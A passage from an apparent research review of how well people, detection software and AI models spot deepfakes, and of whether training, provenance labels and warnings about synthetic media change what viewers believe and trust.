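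The listening game implies a change of about 0.06 units of d′ a year, but the choice of speech systems alone could reverse its direction. For portraits, d′ rose instead, from about zero for a 2020 generator to about 2 for two generators in 2025. For video, it fell from 1.66 to near zero, but the first figure is for altered footage of famous men and the second is for wholly generated scenes. These changes don't reflect a single process, so an average annual rate would be meaningless. The results do support the narrower conclusion that the best current generators leave little evidence that people can see in photographs of objects and in some kinds of video.

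Researchers could get a better measurement by testing a new sample of people each year on the same archive of old fakes and genuine items, plus new fakes from the most widely used generators. Changes in accuracy on the archived items would show how viewers had changed, and the difference in accuracy between old and new fakes would show the effect of the generators. The archive would have to stay private, or people and detection software could learn its contents.

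### People against automated detectors

People can still see some signs that software misses. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) became interested in this after a US judge asked them to make a deepfake of him chopping wood. The camera moved and the axe sometimes hid his face, and detectors failed to recognize the video as fake. Their study, *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, compared 200 people with 95 detectors on a standard set of face swaps and on new ones made from people's recordings of everyday activities at home.

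| Material | People's accuracy | Software's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Home recordings (Postiglione and colleagues) | 78.4% | 53.7%, average of 95 detectors |
| Standard face swaps (Postiglione and colleagues) | 74.3% | 61.0%, average of 95 detectors |
| Videos from a 2020 collection (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 63% | 49%, better of two detectors |
| StyleGAN2 faces (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 49% | 97%, better of two detectors |
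| Voices (Müller and Choong) | 68.7% | 94.5%, one detector |
| Photographs of objects (Tan and colleagues) | 64.8% | 78.9%, best of four general AI models |

The video results are good evidence that people can beat the detectors in these tests, but not that they can beat every detector. The average of 95 programs includes many that nobody would choose. On the home recordings, though, all the detectors scored around 50%, so choosing a better one would have helped little. The detectors usually erred by labelling genuine videos as fake, while people more often missed the fakes. The software tested by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues labelled 86% of the genuine videos as fake.

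Combining judgments improved accuracy more than replacing people with software. In the study by Postiglione and colleagues, pooled human ratings were right on 92.8% of the home recordings, and adding the detectors barely changed this (92.4%). On the standard face swaps, adding the detectors raised accuracy from 89.0% to 94.1%.

People's advantage over detectors may not extend to fully generated video. In *Reality Perception Gap*, the best detector caught 73.9% of fakes and accepted 56.1% of genuine clips. That was a better overall balance than the human participants achieved, although they judged only a small selection of clips. But when the researchers limited false alarms to 1% of genuine clips, no specialized detector in their main comparison caught more than about 14% of the fakes. A platform that scanned millions of mostly genuine videos would need a false alarm rate of 1% or lower.

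General-purpose AI models can also detect synthetic images, and they have improved quickly. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same portraits that people had judged. In June 2026, the best models matched people in their 20s and 30s. A month later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their 20s and 66% for those in their 60s. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified every synthetic portrait but also mislabelled 22.7% of the genuine photographs as AI-generated.

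The models' thresholds varied far more than people's. Across the 19 models, c ranged from −1.10 to +1.45, while it stayed close to zero for every age group of people. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test with different practice pictures, about a quarter of the models' answers changed at least once. A chatbot's answer about whether a portrait is real may therefore depend on which model the user chooses and how they ask.

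On Tan's photographs of objects, four models from late 2025 labelled none of the 200 genuine photographs synthetic, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the pictures from Gemini 3 Pro Image, compared with 48.5% for people. Such caution is useful where fakes are rare. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the four, caught 57.8% of all the synthetic pictures, and its false alarm rate is probably below about 1.5%, given that it made no errors on the 200 genuine photographs. If 1% of pictures were synthetic, a false alarm rate of 1.5% or lower would mean that at least 28% of its warnings were right, compared with about 2% for the people in the test.

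### Which signs have faded and which remain

Researchers rarely count how often a given sign appears in the output of successive generators, so the table combines results from separate tests, including some from earlier sections. It shows how evident each sign still was in the material they used.

| Sign | Status in recent tests |
|---|---|
| Robotic intonation, odd pauses or breathing | Faded in modern voice systems |
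| Seam or blur around a swapped face | Still possible in face swaps, irrelevant when a program generates the whole scene |
| Wrong or garbled lettering | Unreliable, since viewers called 71% of synthetic receipts fake but also 51% of genuine ones |
| Wrong hands, faces or movements | Weaker, but clips with these subjects were still the easiest in one recent video test |
| Waxy or painted-looking surfaces | Still useful for portraits made in mid-2025 |
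| Objects that split, merge or change during a clip | Still present in some Veo 3.1 videos |

The receipts show how a well-known sign can mislead people. Early image generators were notorious for nonsense lettering, and blurred or crumpled print can look similar. Tan's participants were more likely to call receipts synthetic than any other type of picture, but they were no better than usual at telling fake receipts from genuine ones. They made the opposite mistake with pictures of damaged electronics, accepting 43% of the synthetic ones as real, perhaps because a cracked screen has no well-known AI flaw to look for.

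The evidence about faces and hands comes from a test by Runway, which sells a video generator. TechRadar's *Most people now can't separate AI videos from reality* reports that participants did best on clips with human faces, hands or actions, where their accuracy was between 58% and 65%. Runway benefits from publicity about how realistic its videos are, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Still, the result makes sense, because people have watched hands and faces move all their lives.

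Kim and Kim asked participants which signs they had used to judge portraits. Among those taking the test on a phone, people who mentioned texture scored 4.0 percentage points higher than those who didn't, after adjusting for age, sex and the other signs they reported. The advantage was 2.4 points for people who mentioned a painting-like appearance and 1.9 for those who mentioned intuition. Other common answers had no reliable link with accuracy. These differences are small, and people who are good at the task may simply be better at describing texture.

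Fine texture is also hard to see on a small screen. People who used a computer scored 3.65 points higher than phone users, and accuracy declined with age more than twice as steeply on phones. Participants chose their own device, so the screen may not fully explain these differences. But if the remaining signs are mostly subtle, people scrolling on a phone will stop being able to see them sooner than people who sit down to examine a picture.

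When an obvious sign of synthetic media fades, ordinary viewers' ability to detect it can drop more than that of people taking a detection test, because test-takers are already looking for flaws and may find a subtler one.

### What training adds

The largest training experiment here compared five short lessons. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, recruited 1,200 Americans and analyzed the answers of 1,112. One lesson described five kinds of error in AI images: bad anatomy, an overly perfect style, objects that could not work, impossible shadows or reflections, and cultural mistakes. Another added a picture illustrating each one. The others were a game of finding the errors, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work. Everyone then judged 10 fake and 5 real images.

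| Lesson | Fakes caught | Real images called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 16.0% | 1.28 | 0.35 |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 17.0% | 1.44 | 0.23 |
| Tips with pictures | 74.3% | 20.0% | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| Finding errors in a game | 65.7% | 18.6% | 1.30 | 0.24 |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 15.7% | 1.26 | 0.38 |
| How generators work | 64.5% | 16.0% | 1.37 | 0.31 |

Only the written tips and the tips with pictures produced a statistically significant increase in the share of fakes caught. Most of the 13-point gain from the tips with pictures came from a lower threshold for calling something fake. If that group had kept the untrained group's sensitivity and changed only its threshold, it would have caught about 71% of the fakes. Higher sensitivity accounts for the other 3 or 4 points. This split is approximate because it is calculated from group averages.

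Geissler and colleagues conclude that the lessons did not make people more skeptical of real images, but their statistical test was inconclusive and does not rule out such an effect. For the tips with pictures, the results are compatible with anything from a gain of about 1 point in accuracy on real images to a loss of about 9.

After two weeks, 764 participants returned and judged new images. Those who had seen the tips with pictures caught 68.4% of the fakes and the untrained group caught 63.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to show whether a modest benefit lasted, because even the full sample could reliably detect only gains of about 7 or 8 points, and almost a third of the participants had dropped out.

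Immediately after training, three of the lessons reduced participants' stated willingness to share images they had correctly identified as fake. That effect had disappeared two weeks later.

A longer lesson helped professionals improve, but by less than the headline result suggests. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US government intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson with 57 example images. The analysts judged one set of images before it and another afterward, with half of them starting on each set. The paper reports a 9-point rise in accuracy, including a 14-point rise on real images. Its published regression results imply these averages:

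| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts who started with set A | Set A: 72% | Set B: 73% |
| Analysts who started with set B | Set B: 68% | Set A: 78% |

On the same images, trained analysts scored 6 points higher than untrained ones on set A and 5 points higher on set B, an average gain of about 5.5 points. The published figure is instead the second group's gain (10 points) minus the first group's (1 point). Because both groups received the training, subtracting one gain from the other removes the shared benefit and mostly measures how much easier set A was.

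Repeating the calculation for each type of image gives a gain of about 8 points on AI images and 3 on real ones, the reverse of the paper's emphasis. Kamali and colleagues' separate signal detection analysis, which averages the two groups, supports this reading, with a rise of 0.36 in d′ and a small, statistically uncertain shift toward saying "AI". These results are evidence that the analysts learned to tell AI images from real ones, and they are stronger than the evidence for any of the five short lessons.

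Every analyst took the lesson, so practice on the first 40 images could also have contributed to their improvement. But practice without feedback seems to do little. Tan's participants were no more accurate at the end of their session than at the start, and Pavão found limited improvement among people who played his image game repeatedly. The analysts weren't tested again later, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasted.

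People can also change what they look for without becoming more accurate. In *Spotting fakes*, a study from James Cook University in Australia, Holmes, Somoray and colleagues (2025) gave about half of 391 participants a list of tips, such as checking the skin on the cheeks and forehead. All the participants then judged 20 short videos. Accuracy was 60% with the tips and 61% without them.

| What participants said they used | Without tips | With tips |
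|---|---|---|
| Lighting, texture, color or resolution | 28.7% | 43.4% |
| Eye movements, including blinking | 9.6% | 21.1% |
| Skin in general | 1.1% | 15.7% |
| Body movement | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Gut feeling | 10.1% | 0.6% |

The question may have caused part of this shift, because participants who had received tips had to say which of them had helped most, while the others described their strategy. In a separate experiment, Holmes and colleagues tracked the gaze of 32 people who had not received the tips. These viewers looked mostly at the eyes and mouth, and the time they spent on either was unrelated to their accuracy. The evidence that training redirected attention therefore comes from participants' own reports rather than from eye tracking.

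Several differences could explain why written tips helped in one experiment and not the other. Geissler and colleagues described errors common in AI images and tested people on such images. The Australian videos were face swaps from a 2020 collection, and their flaws may not have matched the tips. Holmes and colleagues also told participants that exactly half the videos were fake, so the tips could do little to raise the hit rate by making people more suspicious.

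The American lessons face a similar problem as generators improve. Their example pictures came mostly from DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023, and many of the test images came from the same program or others of that period. None of the three studies tested whether lessons based on one generation of fakes help people detect the next. The 14-point gap between Google's two image generators in Tan's test is about as large as the largest gain from any of the five lessons, so a newer generator could cancel that gain even if people remembered everything they learned.

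### Trained people who are not looking for fakes

None of these experiments tested trained people after a delay and without telling them to look for fakes. Geissler's participants were retested after two weeks, but they were again asked to classify images as real or fake. The analysts and the Australian participants took their tests immediately after training. The LinkedIn experiment in an earlier section came closer, because it asked trained people to accept or ignore connection requests instead of judging authenticity, but they had just learned that some profiles might be AI-generated.

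Lessons about visible errors may do little for people who never consider whether an image is fake. Suppose viewers consider it 45% of the time, as one explanation of the presidential experiment assumes, and then judge as well as Geissler's participants. Untrained viewers would suspect about 28% of fakes and 7% of real images, and the tips with pictures would raise those figures to 33% and 9%. Untrained viewers would get almost exactly the same results as those given the tips if they considered the question 55% of the time.

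Training could also make people consider more often whether media is synthetic, for example by teaching them to recognize a waxy face as soon as they see one. Researchers could test this by training half of a group and, some weeks later, giving everyone an unprompted test with open answers, presented as an unrelated study of news or advertising.

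## Whether provenance labels work on people who are not looking for them

Training aims to help people spot fakes unaided. A provenance label, which is a notice or attached record of an item's origin, could spare them the effort. Someone who would never wonder whether a video is real might see "AI-generated" under it and learn that it is synthetic. But this works only if somebody attaches the information when creating the video, the platform keeps and displays it, and the viewer notices the label, understands it, believes it and acts on it.

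### How labels get attached and lost

Platforms learn that an item is synthetic from signed metadata, from invisible watermarks or from the person who posts it.

The main standard for signed metadata is C2PA, whose records are called Content Credentials. The program that generates a picture records that fact in the file and adds a digital signature, which lets others check who issued the record and whether anyone has changed it. The record is stored in the file but not in the picture itself, so a screenshot doesn't include it. It also covers only the picture's origin. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) points out that a valid signature doesn't establish that the content is accurate.

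A watermark such as Google's SynthID is a pattern in the picture that people can't see but detection software can read. Losing the metadata doesn't remove the watermark, but editing the picture can make it unreadable. Someone who wants to deceive people can also use a generator that adds neither metadata nor a watermark.

Declarations depend on the poster's honesty and on what they count as AI. One creator interviewed by LeeYouk had used AI to adapt magazine images to a layout without disclosing it. The creator considered the edits minor and worried that viewers would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. This worry has some basis, since LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. Even honest creators therefore have a reason not to disclose AI use, and people who post fakes to deceive have a stronger one.

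### What four platforms labeled in 2026

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) tested how platforms use this information. The researchers asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic picture and video of a person walking down a street, and got 17 files because some tools made only one of the two. In September 2026 they posted all 17 on Instagram, TikTok and X, and also posted the eight videos on YouTube. A day later, 36 of the 59 posts (61%) had an AI label. The last column of the table comes from a separate collection of ordinary posts.

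| Platform | Test posts labeled | AI labels on ordinary posts that viewers can see without a click |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 60% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | 82% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | 100% |

The 61% slightly understates how often platforms responded to standard signals, because the two files from the generator Luma had only a visible watermark. Excluding those files, the platforms labeled 34 of 52 posts, or 65%. Many of the remaining misses are hard to excuse. OpenAI's files had metadata, Content Credentials and a SynthID watermark, but neither TikTok nor YouTube labeled them. TikTok recognized the output of its own CapCut tool, and X recognized the output of its own Grok model. However, X missed both CapCut files, and YouTube missed the Grok video. All the posts came from one new account on one day, so the percentages for single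 platforms are rough.

Earlier tests had worse results. The publication Indicator made 516 test posts and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite Indicator's 2026 labeling rates of about 50% for YouTube, a third for TikTok and 14% for Instagram. The tests used different files, but that probably doesn't fully explain the rise on Instagram from 14% to 82%.

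Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts again where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could read. Only TikTok consistently attached a new record of its label to the file. Someone who saves an AI video from one platform and posts it on another may therefore upload a file with no metadata, leaving the second platform with less evidence than the first had that the video is AI-generated.

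The uploads show what platforms do with files that nobody has tampered with. To see what happens in practice, the researchers collected 10,722 recent posts from the same platforms and examined 500 closely. Of these, 400 came from searches for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump". The researchers judged 43 of the 400 to be deepfakes, using a broad definition based on European Union guidelines that includes any synthetic scene viewers could take for real. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be between 20% and 48%. Among the deepfakes in the whole sample that had a view count, the median was 160,000 views.

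The 33% applies only to deepfakes that experts could recognize. The researchers required clear signs before calling a post synthetic, and five posts where they had found no such signs turned out to have an AI label. Label coverage is unknown for the most convincing fakes, where viewers need labels most. It could be higher than 33%, because metadata doesn't depend on visible flaws, or lower, if people who make convincing fakes are more careful to remove the metadata.

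Viewers may not see a label even when a platform has applied one. Instagram and YouTube place some labels only in the post's description, one or two clicks away. TikTok accepts a hashtag as disclosure, and *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* shows examples in which viewers would have to expand a long caption to find the hashtag.

### What the law requires in December 2026

According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, two duties under the EU's AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable marks on its output, and those who use AI to make deepfakes must visibly disclose it. Systems already on the market had until December 2. The upload test took place between those two dates, so a repeat in 2027 might find more files with usable signals.

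The Act exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, which may cover a large share of the people who post deepfakes on social media. Its duties also apply to those who make synthetic media, not to the platforms that show it. The Digital Services Act lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one way the largest platforms could reduce risks. EU guidance sets an expectation that these platforms use such markings, but the law does not directly require them.

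California's AI Transparency Act requires covered AI providers to embed a hidden disclosure in generated pictures, video and audio, and to offer users a visible one. Under Assembly Bill 853, a 2025 amendment, these duties start on August 2, 2026, but large platforms don't have to show users the provenance information in a file until January 1, 2027.

### Whether people notice a label while scrolling

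There seems to be no good figure for how many people notice an AI label while scrolling, but the available evidence suggests that many do not. Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 18 social media users from the EU and the United States for *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. Many had not noticed AI labels even on platforms that already used them, and some had never heard of such labels. In interviews for *Signals of Provenance* (2025), sighted and blind users often missed single-line labels and disclosures hidden in descriptions.

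People can miss a label even when they have only one post to look at. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each participant a single post with a small banner under the picture. Some participants said afterwards that they had not noticed the banner at first glance, but the researchers did not count how many.

Most other label experiments make sure that participants see the label, or tell them about it in advance. In a survey that followed the focus groups, Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants that the platform labeled images that might be AI-generated, then asked them to identify posts with false claims. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), participants looked at each labeled face for four seconds, longer than people usually spend on an item in a feed. Other researchers showed a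 warning before a video started. These designs have the same weakness as prompted detection tests, because they raise the question of authenticity for the viewer. They can measure how a label affects people who read it, but not how many people will read it.

Suppose a third of deepfakes have labels, 60% to 100% of those labels are visible without a click, and half of viewers notice a visible label. Viewers would then notice a label on only 10% to 16% of the deepfakes they see. The "half" is a guess, but even if everyone noticed every visible label, the figure would be no higher than 33%.

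Researchers could use eye tracking to measure whether people look at AI labels, instead of guessing. Advertising studies have already tracked people's eyes as they scroll normally through mock Instagram feeds, and the same method would work for AI labels. Asking people what they remember would be less reliable. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked their survey participants whether any human-made images had been falsely labeled as AI-generated. In the group where a third of the human-made images had been, 52.8% said yes, compared with 48.9% in the group where none had.

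### What people take an AI label to mean

Wittenberg and colleagues compared process labels, which describe how an image was made, with harm labels, which warn that it may mislead. In two experiments in late 2023, they showed 7,579 Americans a post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some participants saw no label. The others saw one of several banners, such as "AI-generated", "manipulated", "false", or a combined notice that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people. Participants said how likely they were to engage with the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

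Labels reduced belief by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A drop of 0.25 would move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabeled group to about its 40th percentile, so most people believed a labeled post nearly as much as an unlabeled one. The wording made some difference. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" reduced it by 0.27. In the second, the combined notice had the largest effect, 0.34.

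The "AI-generated" label had no reliable effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. For sharing, the estimated reductions were 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, and the data rule out a reduction of more than about 0.18. In the first experiment, all the labels that did not mention AI reduced people's stated intention to share. Wittenberg and colleagues conclude that process labels suit platforms that only want to inform people, while harm labels suit platforms that want to limit the spread of misinformation. A platform can apply a process label automatically, but somebody has to judge whether a post misleads before applying a harm label.

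*Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage et al., 2025) tested ten label designs on 911 people. The labels made participants more likely to believe that content was AI-generated but did not significantly change whether they would like, comment on or share it.

The experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading posts, so any loss of belief was an improvement. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested both true and false headlines. In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, the label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. Participants took the label to mean that AI had produced the whole story, not that the headline was false, though a journalist might have used AI only to help with the wording.

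The label also made people less willing to share headlines, though it did not have this effect on images in the other experiments. This may be because people will share a striking picture for its own sake but have little reason to share a headline they doubt. With both headlines and images, people treated how something was made as evidence of whether it was true.

AI labels can mislead people about which posts to believe. The Debrief describes an experiment in which more than 400 people read science posts written by GPT-4 in the style of the Chinese platform Sina Weibo. Some posts were accurate and others imitated common rumors. Adding an AI label made readers find the accurate posts less credible and the false ones more credible. This is a single result with text on one subject, but it is a reason not to assume that labels will at least make people more cautious.

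### Whether labeled content still persuades

An AI label could also fail even when people believe it, because the message may still influence them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Most people believed the label they saw, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were.

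The readers were not necessarily mistaken, since an argument about student athletes is as good or bad as its reasons, whoever wrote it. The word "expert" may also have made the AI seem more authoritative. According to a Stanford HAI brief on the experiment, a label could raise or lower trust, because people tend to trust human writers more but may also associate AI with technical sophistication.

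Origin matters much more for a video of a confession, because the video is no evidence of guilt if the person never said the words. Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether people treat a deepfaked confession as no evidence of guilt, using their videos of the official and the vegan influencer described earlier. Some participants read before watching that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In two of the three experiments, a comparison group watched a version in which background noise covered the incriminating words.

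| Experiment | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Confession inaudible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, 2022 | not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| Official, 2023 | 86.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| Influencer, 2024 | 87.5% | 56.0% | not tested |

The percentages are the shares of participants who judged the person guilty and based this on the video. The warning lowered them by roughly 30 to 40 percentage points, but about half of the people who read it still relied on the confession. Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain this, because 45% to 54% of the warned viewers who agreed that the video was a deepfake still used it as evidence of guilt.

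The fictional setting may have inflated these numbers. Some participants may have answered about the story, in which a man on screen confesses, just as film viewers call a character guilty while knowing that an actor is speaking. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

The set-up in Spearing, Norgard and colleagues' *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026) is less open to this objection. Its 1,250 British participants read about a hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake of a supposed witness who named a local politician as the driver, so the person on screen was not the person whose guilt they had to judge. Half of these viewers first saw a warning, for at least five seconds, that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and so its content was likely to be false. The warning made participants much more likely to think the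 video fake, by about 1.2 standard deviations (calculated from the published test statistics), but reduced their belief in the politician's guilt by only about 0.76. Warned viewers still considered him more likely to be guilty than people who had seen no video.

The case was still fictional, but the pattern matches that of the confessions. The effect on belief was also about three times the average effect of the small banners that Wittenberg and colleagues tested. The outcomes differ too much for an exact comparison, but a full-screen warning that calls the content likely false should have a larger effect than a line of text under a picture, which is closer to what social media labels usually look like.

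A warning also seems to prompt people to look for flaws. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, 52 warned participants accepted that the video was a deepfake. When they explained why, 42% mentioned the warning and 62% mentioned something in the video itself, such as a visual defect. If labels work partly by making people examine the video, they will become less effective as the defects disappear.

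### What people infer from a missing label

Partial labeling could do harm if people take the lack of a label as a sign that a post is trustworthy. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested this in their survey of 1,354 people from the EU and the United States. Participants judged the claims in 24 posts. Half of the posts had human-made images and half had AI-generated ones, and half of the claims in each set were true. One group saw no labels, and another saw a correct label on every AI image. For a third group, one in three labels was missing or misplaced.

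| Type of post | Effect of labels on correct judgments of the claim |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer |
| False claim, human-made image | Fewer |
| True claim, human-made image | No reliable change |

Labels slightly increased how often participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images, from 82.1% without a label to 84.9% with one. But they also made participants more likely to believe false claims that came with ordinary photographs. Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, with a sensitivity of 0.41 compared with 0.47 for those who saw none. This is good evidence that the labels did not help people judge truth, but weaker evidence that they made people worse at it, because the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046).

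The task may have encouraged participants to rely on labels, since they had to find false claims and had just read that the platform labeled AI images. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect on unlabeled headlines. Photographs could differ from headlines in this respect, but with one result on each side, harm from missing labels is plausible but not established.

On the platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined, a missing label is only weak evidence that a post is not a deepfake. About 11% of the 400 posts in their risk-related searches were deepfakes. If 9% of these posts had labels, as in the larger collection, about 364 had none, and 29 of those were deepfakes. A missing label would therefore lower the estimated chance of a deepfake only from 11% to about 8%.

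One remedy would be to label genuine material as well. YouTube has begun showing a "Captured with a camera" notice in the description of some videos whose metadata confirms it, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues. Posts would then be confirmed as synthetic, confirmed as camera footage, or unknown, which would make it clearer that an unlabeled post is unverified. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment that labeled both human and AI faces, but leaves open whether a "human-made" label reduces people's confidence in unlabeled items. The participants also could not reliably tell the two kinds of face apart, so they had no way to notice a wrong label. Even a correct label would not reveal that a genuine photograph has a false caption.

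### Making fakes look fake

Software can make a fake's flaws obvious instead of adding a written label. Josephs and colleagues tested this with a program that predicts which parts of a synthetic face contain flaws people would notice, then exaggerates the movement there. The face ripples and warps as it speaks, so viewers don't have to find, read or interpret a label.

The researchers repeated their browsing experiments with another 900 people, who saw these distorted fakes mixed with unaltered genuine clips.

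| Version | Hit rate, ordinary fakes | Hit rate, distorted fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.3% | 95.1% |
| Only 20% of clips fake | 54.8% | 94.9% |
| Two-second clips | 65.3% | 94.4% |
| Compressed video | 65.5% | 93.2% |
| Counting task | 67.4% | 92.6% |

Conditions that had lowered viewers' detection by 6 to 19 percentage points lowered it by at most 2.5 when the fake faces rippled. Rippling was obvious even in a blurred clip or to someone counting digits, unlike the faint signs in an ordinary deepfake.

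Distortion was also more convincing than text. In a second experiment, 298 people rated how sure they were that a video was fake, then saw either a written verdict from a supposed AI detector or the distorted version, and could change their answer. The two worked equally well for easy fakes, but with harder ones, people who saw the distortion ended up more accurate and more confident because they changed their answers more often. Written verdicts leave room for doubt about the software. Josephs and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people helped by a detector with 90% accuracy reached only 63% themselves.

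Both experiments assumed perfect detection. In the first, the researchers distorted every fake and no genuine clip. In the second, they supplied the detector's correct answers themselves. Real detectors are far less accurate. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the specialized detectors in the main *Reality Perception Gap* comparison caught at most about 14% of the fakes. If 1% of videos were fake, a platform using such a detector would distort about seven genuine videos for every fake it caught. A wrong distortion would make a real person's face look artificial and remove the visual evidence that it was genuine, whereas a wrong text label leaves the picture intact for viewers to judge.

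The method also works only on fakes with visible flaws, because it exaggerates those flaws. The fakes in these experiments were face swaps from a 2019 collection, and all had visible flaws. If a fake had none, a platform that identified it from its metadata could still distort it in some other way.

Every participant was looking for fakes, so the hit rates do not measure how people would respond to a distorted face in an ordinary feed. People scrolling past would probably notice it more often than they notice a line of text. But a viewer who has never heard of the method might blame the app or a bad connection.

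## What suspicion does to trust in genuine media

A label marks a particular item as synthetic, but most of what people hear about deepfakes is less specific. News reports, awareness campaigns and politicians warn that convincing fakes exist but leave people to work out which videos to doubt, and people will doubt some genuine ones.

Doubting one video, distrusting the media in general and abandoning a trusted outlet are different effects of suspicion, though researchers often describe them all as a loss of trust. A viewer may reject a clip without thinking less of the news as a whole. Someone who trusts all news a little less may still spend more time with a favorite newspaper because everything else seems even less reliable.

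### What a lower threshold costs

A general warning that only lowers people's threshold brings extra hits at the cost of extra false alarms. In the bell-curve model, the rate of exchange for a slight lowering is

extra hits / extra false alarms = e^(d′ × c)

where both are in percentage points and e is about 2.72. The ratio is the height of the curve for synthetic items divided by the height of the curve for genuine ones, measured at the threshold. For the viewers who wrote freely about presidential videos (d′ = 1.10, c = 1.01), it is about 3, so each additional point of false alarms would bring three points of hits. For someone whose threshold is already at zero, the exchange is one for one. It is also one for one, whatever the threshold, for fakes that people cannot tell from genuine items.

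If only 1% of videos are fake, a message that raises the rejection rate three times as much for fakes as for genuine videos still leads people to reject about 33 more genuine videos for each extra fake they catch. A message that also teaches people what to look for, like the illustrated tips Geissler and colleagues tested, can do slightly better because it improves their ability to tell fake videos from genuine ones.

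### Warnings about political deepfakes

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested a general warning on real and fake versions of the same speech in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. In 2020, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before using conventional medicine. Half saw the original recording and half saw a face-swapped version. Half of each group also saw a message above the video warning that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. At the end of the survey, participants rated how much they agreed that the video was a deepfake, from −3 to +3.

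The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, so the warning seems to have made people more suspicious without making them more discerning. But participants could not tell the two versions apart even without the warning, so changing their threshold for suspicion could not have helped them. The result is therefore weak evidence about fakes with visible flaws. The presidential experiment provides better evidence about those, and in it, seeing an obvious deepfake first raised suspicion of fabricated and genuine speeches by similar amounts.

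In a second experiment, Ternovski and colleagues used only genuine footage. The 1,925 participants, who all knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican, watched a 2002 clip in which he promised to protect a woman's right to choose, an unusual position in his party. The warning raised the share who agreed that the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also lowered the share who said Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion, by 14.1 percentage points.

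Participants in Ternovski and colleagues' study read the warning about deepfakes immediately before the video. In daily life, days may pass between a news report about deepfakes and a politician's speech, and the warning's effect may fade. People may also hear many such warnings, which could strengthen the effect. The researchers tested neither possibility and caution that less alarming messages might not have the same effect.

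A platform's warnings on particular videos could also make people more skeptical of videos that carry none, according to Lewis and colleagues, whose warned viewers often judged genuine clips of Tom Cruise to be fake. This added skepticism would be the opposite of the false reassurance that a missing label may give.

A deepfake can leave people unsure even when it does not deceive them. Lewis and colleagues cite an early experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick, who showed 2,005 British adults a video in which a synthetic Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. Some saw a short excerpt, and others saw the full video, which reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is doing the voice. When asked whether Obama had ever used the insult, 35% to 37% of those who saw an excerpt answered "I don't know", compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video. In every group, between 15% and 17% answered "yes".

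People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less, by about 0.18 points on a four-point scale. Vaccari and Chadwick concluded that deepfakes reduce trust by creating uncertainty. Because participants were randomly assigned to different versions, the experiment is good evidence that an unexplained deepfake creates uncertainty. It is weaker evidence that uncertainty then reduces trust, because people who tend to be unsure may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure. The estimated loss of trust from the uncertainty the deepfake created was also tiny, at 0.015 points. Everyone saw some version of the deepfake, so the experiment could not compare their trust with that of people who saw none.

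### A quiz for newspaper readers

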